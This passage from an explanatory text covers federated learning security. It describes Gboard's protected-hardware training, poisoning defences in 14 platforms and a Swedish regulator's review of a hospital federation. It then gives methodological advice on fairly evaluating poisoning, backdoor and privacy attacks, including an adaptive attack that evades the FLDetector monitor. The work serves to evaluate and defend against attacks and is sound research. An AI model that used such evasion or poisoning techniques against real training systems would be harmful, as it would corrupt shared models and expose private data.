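The use of such hardware for model training is recent. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (December 2025) reported that Gboard used it mainly for analytics, such as discovering new words, and called its use for training a promising prospect. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues reported that Google now trains Gboard models this way. They say that training is faster and the models are more accurate than under the old system, with stronger privacy guarantees.

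The process has four main steps:

1. Google publishes the training program, along with the software that runs it, in a public log.
2. The phone checks that the log contains the rules for using its data and the software that manages the encryption keys. It then encrypts its data and uploads them.
3. The key service, which also runs on protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to a program that the rules allow.
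4. That program trains the model, adds the noise and releases only the result.

The system also has to prevent leaks when a program restarts after a crash. Suppose a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It must restart from the state saved after one of rounds 200 to 205, not from an earlier one. Otherwise it could release the round 200 model again with different noise, and an observer could learn more by comparing the two versions.

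Under the old system, a determined user could inspect the software on a phone but not on the server. Now anyone can read the server's program and check whether it adds the noise that Google promises. Google can still supply some settings privately while the program runs, so an auditor has to check that none of them could weaken the privacy guarantee.

This protects much better against a dishonest operator, who no longer receives any updates to invert. But Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current protected hardware has known security weaknesses. An attacker who broke it could read the training data directly instead of reconstructing it from an update. The public log is useful only if someone competent reads it.

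### Other companies, hospitals and banks

Daly and colleagues briefly describe other systems. Apple has used federated learning for speech recognition in Siri and for its QuickType keyboard. Meta's system, Papaya, lets phones send updates whenever they are ready and combines them in protected hardware. Intel's OpenFL can also use protected hardware on the clients, so the server can check which code produced an update. This should make model poisoning much harder, but a client could still feed false data to the approved code.

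Daly and colleagues also cite federations that train on hospitals' medical records or banks' fraud data. According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025), such federations usually have 5 to 10 clients. The risks for a hospital or bank therefore can't be judged from Gboard's settings.

Bank secrecy also makes it hard to study real transactions, according to AI Sweden (2025), Sweden's national centre for applied AI. Its researchers therefore worked with two large Swedish banks, Handelsbanken and Swedbank, to create realistic artificial transactions. Experiments on such data can show how an attack works, but the banks' real data may leak more or less information than the artificial data.

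### What 14 software platforms offer

Many organisations use existing software instead of building their own. Chen and colleagues compared 14 platforms, nine from industry and five from universities, and found that 11 list no protection against poisoning.

| Purpose | Platforms | Protection against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | TFF (Google), FLUTE (Microsoft), FedScale, FedLab, PFLlib, Flower | Flower: Krum and Bulyan |
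| Real deployment | FATE (WeBank), IBM FL, MindsporeFL (Huawei), PySyft (OpenMined), FedLearner (ByteDance) | IBM FL: Krum |
| Both | FedScope (Alibaba), PaddleFL (Baidu), FedML | FedScope: Krum, Bulyan and others |

Bulyan is a robust aggregation rule that selects updates with a method such as Krum and then trims extreme values. Seven of the 14 platforms offer secure aggregation, including four of the nine from industry.

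Chen and colleagues take the table as evidence that practitioners have not adopted most of the defences researchers propose. That may be true, but a list of software features can't establish it, because an operator can add a defence the platform lacks or leave a built-in one switched off. Six of the 14 platforms are only for simulation, so their features are weak evidence about deployed systems.

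Google illustrates the difference. The table lists differential privacy as TFF's only privacy feature, yet Google trained two Gboard models with both differential privacy and secure aggregation. TFF also counts as having no protection against poisoning, although the clipping used for differential privacy offers some. Its lack of robust aggregation rules may matter little, since Krum has poor accuracy even without an attack.

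The table is better evidence about defaults. A small company that installs one of these platforms and changes nothing will probably get plain averaging, and may not have anyone who knows to limit the length of updates.

### The Swedish review

In Sweden, a regulator had to judge the risk of an attack before a federation started work. Region Halland, a regional healthcare provider, and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They didn't want to give each other access to patient data, so they planned to train a shared model through federated learning, with support from AI Sweden.

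The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) advised two healthcare providers on federated learning in workshops in autumn 2022 and published its conclusions in March 2023 in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare*. The project used no real personal data, so IMY reviewed a design rather than a working system.

Both providers would train the same type of model on variables such as sex, age and length of stay. After an agreed number of passes through the data, each would send its model's weights to a central server, which would combine them and return the result. IMY considered three legal questions:

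- **May each provider train a model on its own patients' data?** Apparently yes, because Swedish law allows healthcare providers to use patient data to improve the quality of care.
- **Does exchanging the weights disclose patient data to the other provider?** In this case it may, because the weights could "remember" personal data.
- **Would such a disclosure be legal?** Patient data are generally secret, and IMY did not examine whether any exception applied.

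The second answer depended on two possible attacks, one of which was membership inference. A provider would give the shared model real records of its own patients along with invented records, then train a second model to tell the two groups apart from the shared model's predictions. The provider would then use the second model to test other plausible records. Any that seemed to be in the training data but weren't the provider's own would presumably belong to the other provider.

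The other attack was model inversion, in which a provider would start with a random record and keep changing it until the shared model predicted readmission with near certainty. IMY says that such a record was probably in the training data, but this is doubtful because a model can assign an equally high probability to readmission for a patient who was not in that data. The method would also miss patients who were not readmitted.

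The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks' work, and might then succeed. IMY reports no test of either attack. It concluded only that it could not rule out a disclosure in this case, and said this did not apply to every form of federated learning.

IMY could have made the stronger argument that, with only two participants, each can work out the other's update and try gradient inversion, which has worked well in some tests on small batches of tabular data. IMY was therefore right to be concerned, even though one of the attacks it described is unconvincing.

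Later accounts state the finding more firmly or change it. IMY's *English Summary* says the providers "would be disclosing" personal data. AI Sweden's *LeakPro enables collaboration around sensitive data* (2025) says the conclusion was that the models must count as personal data, which goes further than the report. Valadi and colleagues describe the threat as gradient inversion, but the two attacks IMY names are membership inference and model inversion.

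### After the review

Valadi and colleagues report that, as a result of the review, the project was not extended. AI Sweden calls IMY's finding a "guiding negative answer" and says it showed the need to test the risk of each model separately. This led to LeakPro, a two-year project to build software for such tests. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, funded LeakPro with about 10 million kronor. It reports in its summary, *LEAKPRO*, that the project ended in November 2025 with a free, open-source tool.

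Both healthcare providers took part, and IMY joined the reference group. Region Halland is also a partner in the follow-up project. According to AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2 expands successful AI privacy assessment tool* (2026), that project aims to measure how much harm a leak could do as well as how likely it is.

Several of LeakPro's developers also worked on Valadi and colleagues' study of image models. Some of them work at Scaleout, which includes LeakPro in its products. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study provides little evidence about the original case, because the heart failure model used tabular data, not images.

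Other Swedish researchers looked for a technical solution in *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning*. They tested differential privacy and fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute with encrypted numbers, and found the encryption promising. The encryption would hide the weights from the server, but IMY was worried about the other healthcare provider, which would still receive the decrypted shared model.

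Valadi and colleagues also see a shift in Sweden towards treating federated learning as a way to share data responsibly. They cite *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), the report of a government inquiry into privacy technology in public administration. The inquiry wants public bodies to use such technology more, but it repeats IMY's concern that a model may retain personal data, and recommends combining federated learning with other protections. The first shared service it proposes uses secure multi-party computation rather than federated learning. This technique lets several organisations compute a result without revealing their data to each other.

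The inquiry also summarises a 2024 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Under the opinion, an organisation that calls its AI model anonymous must be able to show that nobody can extract personal data from it, and should consider testing the model against extraction attempts. The inquiry found no general guidelines for such tests and warns that, without them, organisations may add more protection than they need or decide not to share data at all.

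In the existing "motivated intruder" test, a reasonably competent person without specialist skills tries to identify people using public sources. This test would be too weak for a case like the Swedish one, where the possible attacker is another healthcare provider that has the model and similar patient data and could hire a specialist for two weeks.

### Why silence about attacks proves little

Xu and colleagues measured the accuracy and privacy guarantees of working models, Chen and colleagues simulated attacks, and IMY reviewed a plan. None of them looked for real attacks on a working federation. Even if a thorough search found no attacks, that would be only weak evidence of safety, especially for the less visible attacks.

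The Gboard results show that nobody wrecked those models, since they performed well enough in live tests for Google to release them. A subtler attack could have escaped notice. In the US English test, users picked the new model's suggestions 0.39% less often than the old model's, and Xu and colleagues considered the two models comparable, so an attack that caused a loss of that size would probably not arouse suspicion. A backdoor might not affect such averages at all.

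Even a complete training failure can look like an ordinary engineering problem. One training run for German made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds, which Xu and colleagues attributed to a method that adjusts the clipping threshold automatically. They were probably right, but an operator whose run fails will usually check the settings before suspecting an attack.

Privacy attacks can be even harder to detect. Clients see no sign of an attack when an honest-but-curious server analyses their stored updates, even if it does so years later. A hospital that runs membership inference on its own copy of the shared model also leaves no trace at the other hospitals. Tampering with the model is riskier for the attacker because a client that keeps a copy may later find the evidence.

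Outsiders can't easily study most federations, and an operator that discovers an attack may prefer to fix the problem quietly. Outsiders could use public logs like Google's to detect a dishonest training program, but not to check whether the phones uploaded honest data.

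## How to evaluate an attack fairly

Researchers can rarely observe attacks on working systems, so they have to estimate most of the risk from simulations. A fair simulation resembles a system that somebody runs or plans to run and gives both the attacker and the defender a reasonable chance of success.

Some of the best advice on evaluating attacks comes from research on defences. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that propose defences against poisoning, and repeated one paper's experiments under harder conditions. *Decoding FL Defenses*, also by Khan and colleagues, extended this work to six pitfalls: easy datasets, IID data, slow training methods, too few kinds of system, weak attacks, and averages that hide how individual clients fare. Several of these match some of the six weaknesses that *Federated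 Learning Attacks Revisited* found in attack papers.

Suppose a paper claims that a poisoning attack threatens phone keyboards. Its test has 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. All of them take part in every round to train a digit classifier on MNIST, and the server has no defence. A fairer test could use posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with as many clients and rounds as in a test by Khan and colleagues.

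| Setting | Original test | Redesigned test | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognising digits | Predicting the next word | The claim is about keyboards |
| Data | MNIST, divided at random | Stack Overflow posts, divided by author | Real users write differently and in different amounts |
| Model | Small convolutional network | Small recurrent network | Gboard has used this type |
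| Clients | 100 | 342,477 | One phone has little influence in a large system |
| Clients per round | All | 50, picked at random | A phone rarely takes part |
| Local training | One step | One pass through the client's data | This is normal for phones |
| Rounds | 200 | 1,500 | The model needs time to reach normal accuracy |
| Malicious share | 20% | Several values from 0.01% to 20% | Readers can see where the attack stops working |
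| Defence | None | None, norm bounding and Multi-Krum | An operator could easily add one |
| Attack | The same throughout | Adapted to each defence | The attacker may know the defence |
| Runs | One | At least five per setting | Chance affects when the server picks an attacker |
| Code | Unpublished | Published with all settings | Others can find mistakes |

### Name the system and the attacker

The researcher should first describe the system: how many clients it has, how many take part in each round, how long they train, and what protection the server already uses. For a privacy attack, the batch size, the number of local steps and the number of updates the server adds together matter most. Researchers often make the mistake of copying these settings from an earlier attack paper. A reviewer has reason to suspect this if a paper makes claims about federated learning in general but simulates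 100 clients without saying what they represent.

Sometimes the researcher should change the claim instead of the test. A 20% share of malicious clients is realistic for a group of five hospitals, so the researcher could simulate five clients, use medical data and claim that the attack threatens small federations.

The paper also has to state what the attacker sees and controls. Many poisoning attacks use the average of the honest updates, which a malicious client normally can't see. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who waited for those updates would also have to wait for the slowest honest client, and might miss the deadline for sending an update. A reviewer should therefore ask how the attacker gets each quantity in the attack's formula. If the attacker estimates the average from the malicious clients' own data, the experiment should use that estimate.

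Evaluations can give defenders unrealistic knowledge too. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, gives Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round. A real server wouldn't know this number, so the benchmark's results for Multi-Krum are probably too favourable.

### Choose data and models that fit the claim

Easy data can hide the effect of poisoning. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean against Fang and colleagues' attack, with 20% of clients malicious and several local steps per round.

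| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| FEMNIST | 82% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 50% |

A researcher who used only MNIST would conclude that the trimmed mean works well. In the example, MNIST probably makes the attack look weaker than it is, while the large malicious share makes it look stronger. The original test can't show which effect is larger.

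Several public datasets record which user produced each example. Dao and colleagues use FEMNIST with 3,550 writers, Reddit posts by 83,293 users, and tweets by 660,120 users. If a paper doesn't say where its clients came from, they were probably created by dividing an ordinary dataset.

Researchers sometimes have no suitable dataset and must create artificial clients. A common method draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven the mixes are. With ten classes and an α of 0.1, most of a client's examples belong to one or two classes. With a very large α, all clients have nearly the same mix. Fang and colleagues instead sort the clients into one group per class and give each group extra examples of its class, so clients in the same group have very similar data.

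The choice between these methods can greatly change the result. Khan and colleagues compared them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with the trimmed mean as the defence. At the most uneven settings they tested, the attack lowered accuracy from 84% to 75% with the grouped clients, but from 86% to 59% with the Dirichlet method. A paper that describes its data only as "non-IID" therefore leaves out essential information.

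Researchers should test an attack on a model that developers would choose for the task. They often pick a small network because earlier attack papers used it, and a reviewer can recognise this when a paper justifies the choice only by citing those papers. If the real model is too expensive to train, researchers can test several smaller versions and check whether the attack gets stronger or weaker as the model grows.

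### Train normally and select clients at random

A badly trained model can make an attack look more harmful. The FedRecover paper, which proposes a method for repairing poisoned models, trained a model on MNIST with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds. An attack lowered the model's accuracy with trimmed-mean aggregation from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues switched to FedAvg and chose better settings, the model reached 98.7% after 50 rounds, and the attack lowered its accuracy by two points instead of 15.

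Faster training can leave an attacker fewer rounds to do damage, but only if the operator stops once the model is good. Some Gboard models trained for thousands of rounds, so a test for such a system should run as long as the real training does. A reviewer should also check the model's accuracy without an attack. If it is still rising at the end of the test, or is far below what others report for the same model and data, the test doesn't represent normal training.

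Normal settings for gradient inversion include the client's usual batch size and number of local steps, as well as batch normalisation in training mode if developers would use it.

Random selection matters most for attacks that need several malicious clients at once. In the original tests of DBA, the backdoor attack with a divided trigger, all the malicious clients took part together. Dao and colleagues let the server pick clients at random and compared DBA with an ordinary trigger of the same size. On CIFAR-10, DBA succeeded 38% of the time and the ordinary trigger 58%. On FEMNIST, the rates were 0.2% and 65%. This reversed the original finding that DBA was stronger. DBA became more successful when they made the attackers take part together again, which supports their view that selection was the cause.

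Phrases such as "fixed frequency" or "one attacker per round" show that the researcher chose when attackers take part. A claim about a real system needs at least one test with randomly selected clients.

### Try simple defences, then adapt the attack

An attack paper should first test the attack against defences that an operator could easily add, such as norm bounding, a cap on the number of examples per client, or a time limit for sending updates. A later version of *BackFed* reports that most backdoor attacks need so much extra training that a time limit could stop them. If a paper tests only plain averaging, its results show only what happens when the operator takes no precautions.

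The defence should be running before the attack begins. Dao and colleagues trained the model with each defence for a while before attacking, because a defence changes the model's training path and the size of later updates. They then tested attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of clients malicious. The table shows the average success rate for the one-round attack and over the last 30 rounds of the repeated attacks.

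| Aggregation rule | One round, scaled updates | Repeated, fixed pattern | Repeated, A3FL | Repeated, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99% | 58% | 97% | 100% |
| Norm bounding | 0% | 49% | 90% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 1% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 76% | 5% | 32% | 100% |

A3FL and IBA adapt the trigger pattern to the shared model. A researcher who tested only the one-round attack would conclude that norm bounding solves the problem, and one who tested only the fixed pattern would recommend Krum. Neither defence stops IBA in this setting, although the setting's malicious share of 10% is far too high to be realistic for a large phone system.

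Researchers should also measure an attack's success on an unpoisoned model, as a control, and report how much poisoning increases it. Dao and colleagues found that optimised patterns could fool the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before anybody had poisoned it. If such an attack reaches 100% after poisoning, the poisoning accounts for only about 40 percentage points.

A defence looks stronger than it is when tested only against weak attacks, just as an attack looks stronger than it is when tested without a defence. About 40% of the 50 defence papers used only simple attacks such as random noise, flipped labels or reversed updates. According to Khan and colleagues, over 95% did not use the strongest attacks known in 2023, though some of the papers are older than those attacks. Simple attacks still belong in a test, since random noise was among the most damaging attacks on CIFAR-10 in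 the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.

The hardest test for a defence is an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get past it. Khan and colleagues built one against FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. If client k sent g_{t−1} in the last round and the shared model has since moved from w_{t−1} to w_t, the server predicts

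ĝ_t = g_{t−1} + H(w_t − w_{t−1})

where H estimates how the update changes as the model moves. The adaptive attacker calculates the same prediction and sends ĝ_t + P. The vector P points in a harmful direction, and its length is the average distance between the clients' real updates and their predictions.

Suppose the model has one parameter, the server predicts an update of 0.15, and honest clients' updates typically differ from the server's predictions by 0.04. An attacker who wants to lower the parameter can send 0.11, which differs from the prediction by no more than a typical honest update does. The server bases its next prediction on 0.11, so the attacker can send a slightly lower update in every round.

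The original FLDetector paper reported good detection. Khan and colleagues tested the adaptive attack in 32 combinations of dataset, training method and malicious share. FLDetector missed every malicious client in 20 of them and caught them all in only two, although the text mentions just one of those two. In a simpler test, FLDetector had already missed every attacker on FEMNIST but caught every attacker on MNIST. The eight FEMNIST combinations are therefore weak evidence about adaptation, and the MNIST results are more informative. The attack assumes that the attacker can estimate how far honest clients' updates are from the ones FLDetector predicts.

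A researcher can build an adaptive attack by searching for the most harmful update that the defence's rule would accept. If the attack fails, the researcher should check that it works with the defence switched off, because a bug in the attack code can look like a successful defence. Reviewers should be sceptical of any paper that tests its defence only against attacks older than the defence.

A new defence should also outperform simpler solutions. FedRecover stores old updates and uses them to estimate what honest clients would send if the server trained the model again without the malicious clients. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the best possible 92%, but on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 it ended 11 and 19 points below the best possible result. In one comparison by Khan and colleagues, FedRecover reached about 76% when clients sent real updates in a fifth of the rounds. Training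 from scratch for the same 40 rounds reached about 80% without the stored updates.

### Repeat the runs and publish the code

Chance can decide the result of a realistic test. In the Stack Overflow example, a malicious share of 0.01% means 34 clients. The server would pick at least one of them in about 7 of the 1,500 rounds on average, but usually anywhere from 3 to 13. The timing also varies, and a backdoor planted in round 1,490 is more likely to survive than one planted in round 100.

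Suppose five runs end with accuracies of 83%, 82%, 84%, 83% and 68%. The attack did serious damage in one run and little in the others, but the mean of 80% could be read as a small loss in every run. With so few runs, the researcher should report every result. Each attacked run should also have a matching run without an attack that uses the same starting model and the same sequence of selected clients.

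Error bars don't always show how much results vary between runs. Chen and colleagues, for example, report the spread over the last rounds, which can't show whether a second run would end the same way. A reviewer should check whether the bars represent variation across rounds, clients or whole runs. Repeated runs take a lot of computing time, but Dao and colleagues cut the time per round by a factor of more than seven in one test by training many simulated clients in parallel.

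Overall accuracy can hide damage to smaller groups. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the examples from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then attacked the model. Overall accuracy fell from 68% to 48%, but average per-class accuracy fell from 52% to 27%. Only 4% of the defence papers in their survey reported results for individual clients. For membership inference, the equivalent precaution is to report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

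Published code lets others find mistakes that readers can't see in the paper. Dao and colleagues found that the code for A3FL, a backdoor attack, let the values of poisoned pixels range from −2 to 2 instead of the valid 0 to 1. Correcting this made the attack much weaker. The code for 3DFed, another backdoor attack, contained a faulty copy of a defence, which made the attack harder to detect. Neurotoxin's code used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it.

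Code also helps when a paper's description is incomplete. Khan and colleagues could not match FedRecover's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with the learning rate given in the original paper, and had to use one ten times as high. A repository should include the settings for every reported result, how the data were divided, and the random seeds, which let others repeat the same random choices.

### Worst-case and realistic tests

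Researchers disagree about whether a test should assume an attacker much stronger than any they expect to meet. Supporters argue that a defence needs a safety margin because attacks improve. Gradient inversion supports this argument, since newer attacks work despite far more local steps than older ones could handle. Khan and colleagues note that most defence papers assume a high share of malicious clients for this reason, and they use 20% themselves, although they consider that share unreasonable in practice.

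Critics object that readers mistake these results for everyday risk. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the 25% share of malicious clients assumed in some attack papers would mean 250 million hacked devices for Gboard. Extreme assumptions can also lead to wasteful defenses. A trimmed mean designed for 20% malicious clients discards 40% of the values for every parameter, even when nobody attacks.

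A test with a strong attacker measures the damage from one attack, and a better attack with the same access might do more. Only a proof can establish an upper limit on the damage, and only under the proof's own assumptions. Tests with a high share of malicious clients are still useful for evaluating a defence, but they don't measure the everyday threat from an attack.

One paper can answer both questions by changing an assumption step by step until the attack fails. For the Stack Overflow example, the researcher could test these malicious shares:

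| Malicious share | Malicious clients | Expected rounds with an attacker, out of 1,500 | Why test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 34 | 7 | Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for model poisoning |
| 0.1% | 342 | 73 | Their limit for data poisoning |
| 1% | 3,425 | 592 | The lowest share Chen and colleagues call practical |
| 5% | 17,124 | 1,385 | A wide safety margin |
| 20% | 68,495 | 1,500 | The share in the original test |

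Researchers should decide in advance what counts as a failed attack, such as one that reduces accuracy by no more than the normal difference between honest runs. They should tune the attack separately for each share of attackers, since the best update for a large group may not be the best for a small one. They should also repeat all the tests with each defence, and report in the abstract both the result under realistic conditions and the share of attackers at which the attack begins to work.

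Khan and colleagues ran a similar series of experiments on Stack Overflow with plain averaging. The attack by Fang and colleagues did substantial damage when 20% of clients were malicious, but none at low shares. Khan and colleagues' paper gives the threshold as 5% in one place and 2% in another. It concludes that plain averaging is robust in large systems, and contrasts this with the losses that Shejwalkar and colleagues found at only 0.01%.

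The attack may explain much of this difference. Fang and colleagues designed it to get past robust aggregation rules, while Shejwalkar and colleagues sent enormous updates that exploit the lack of any limit on their size. The server in the Stack Overflow test also used Adam, which adjusts the size of each step and may have weakened the attack. The series therefore shows where one attack stopped working, but not that plain averaging is safe below that point. Repeating the series with an attack designed for plain averaging could test this.

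Researchers can test privacy attacks the same way, by increasing the number of local steps, the batch size or the number of clients whose updates the server adds together until reconstruction fails. Anyone with a better attack can then start from that point. If a gradient inversion attack fails early, the feasibility probe by Valadi and colleagues can help show whether the gradient gave the search any useful information.
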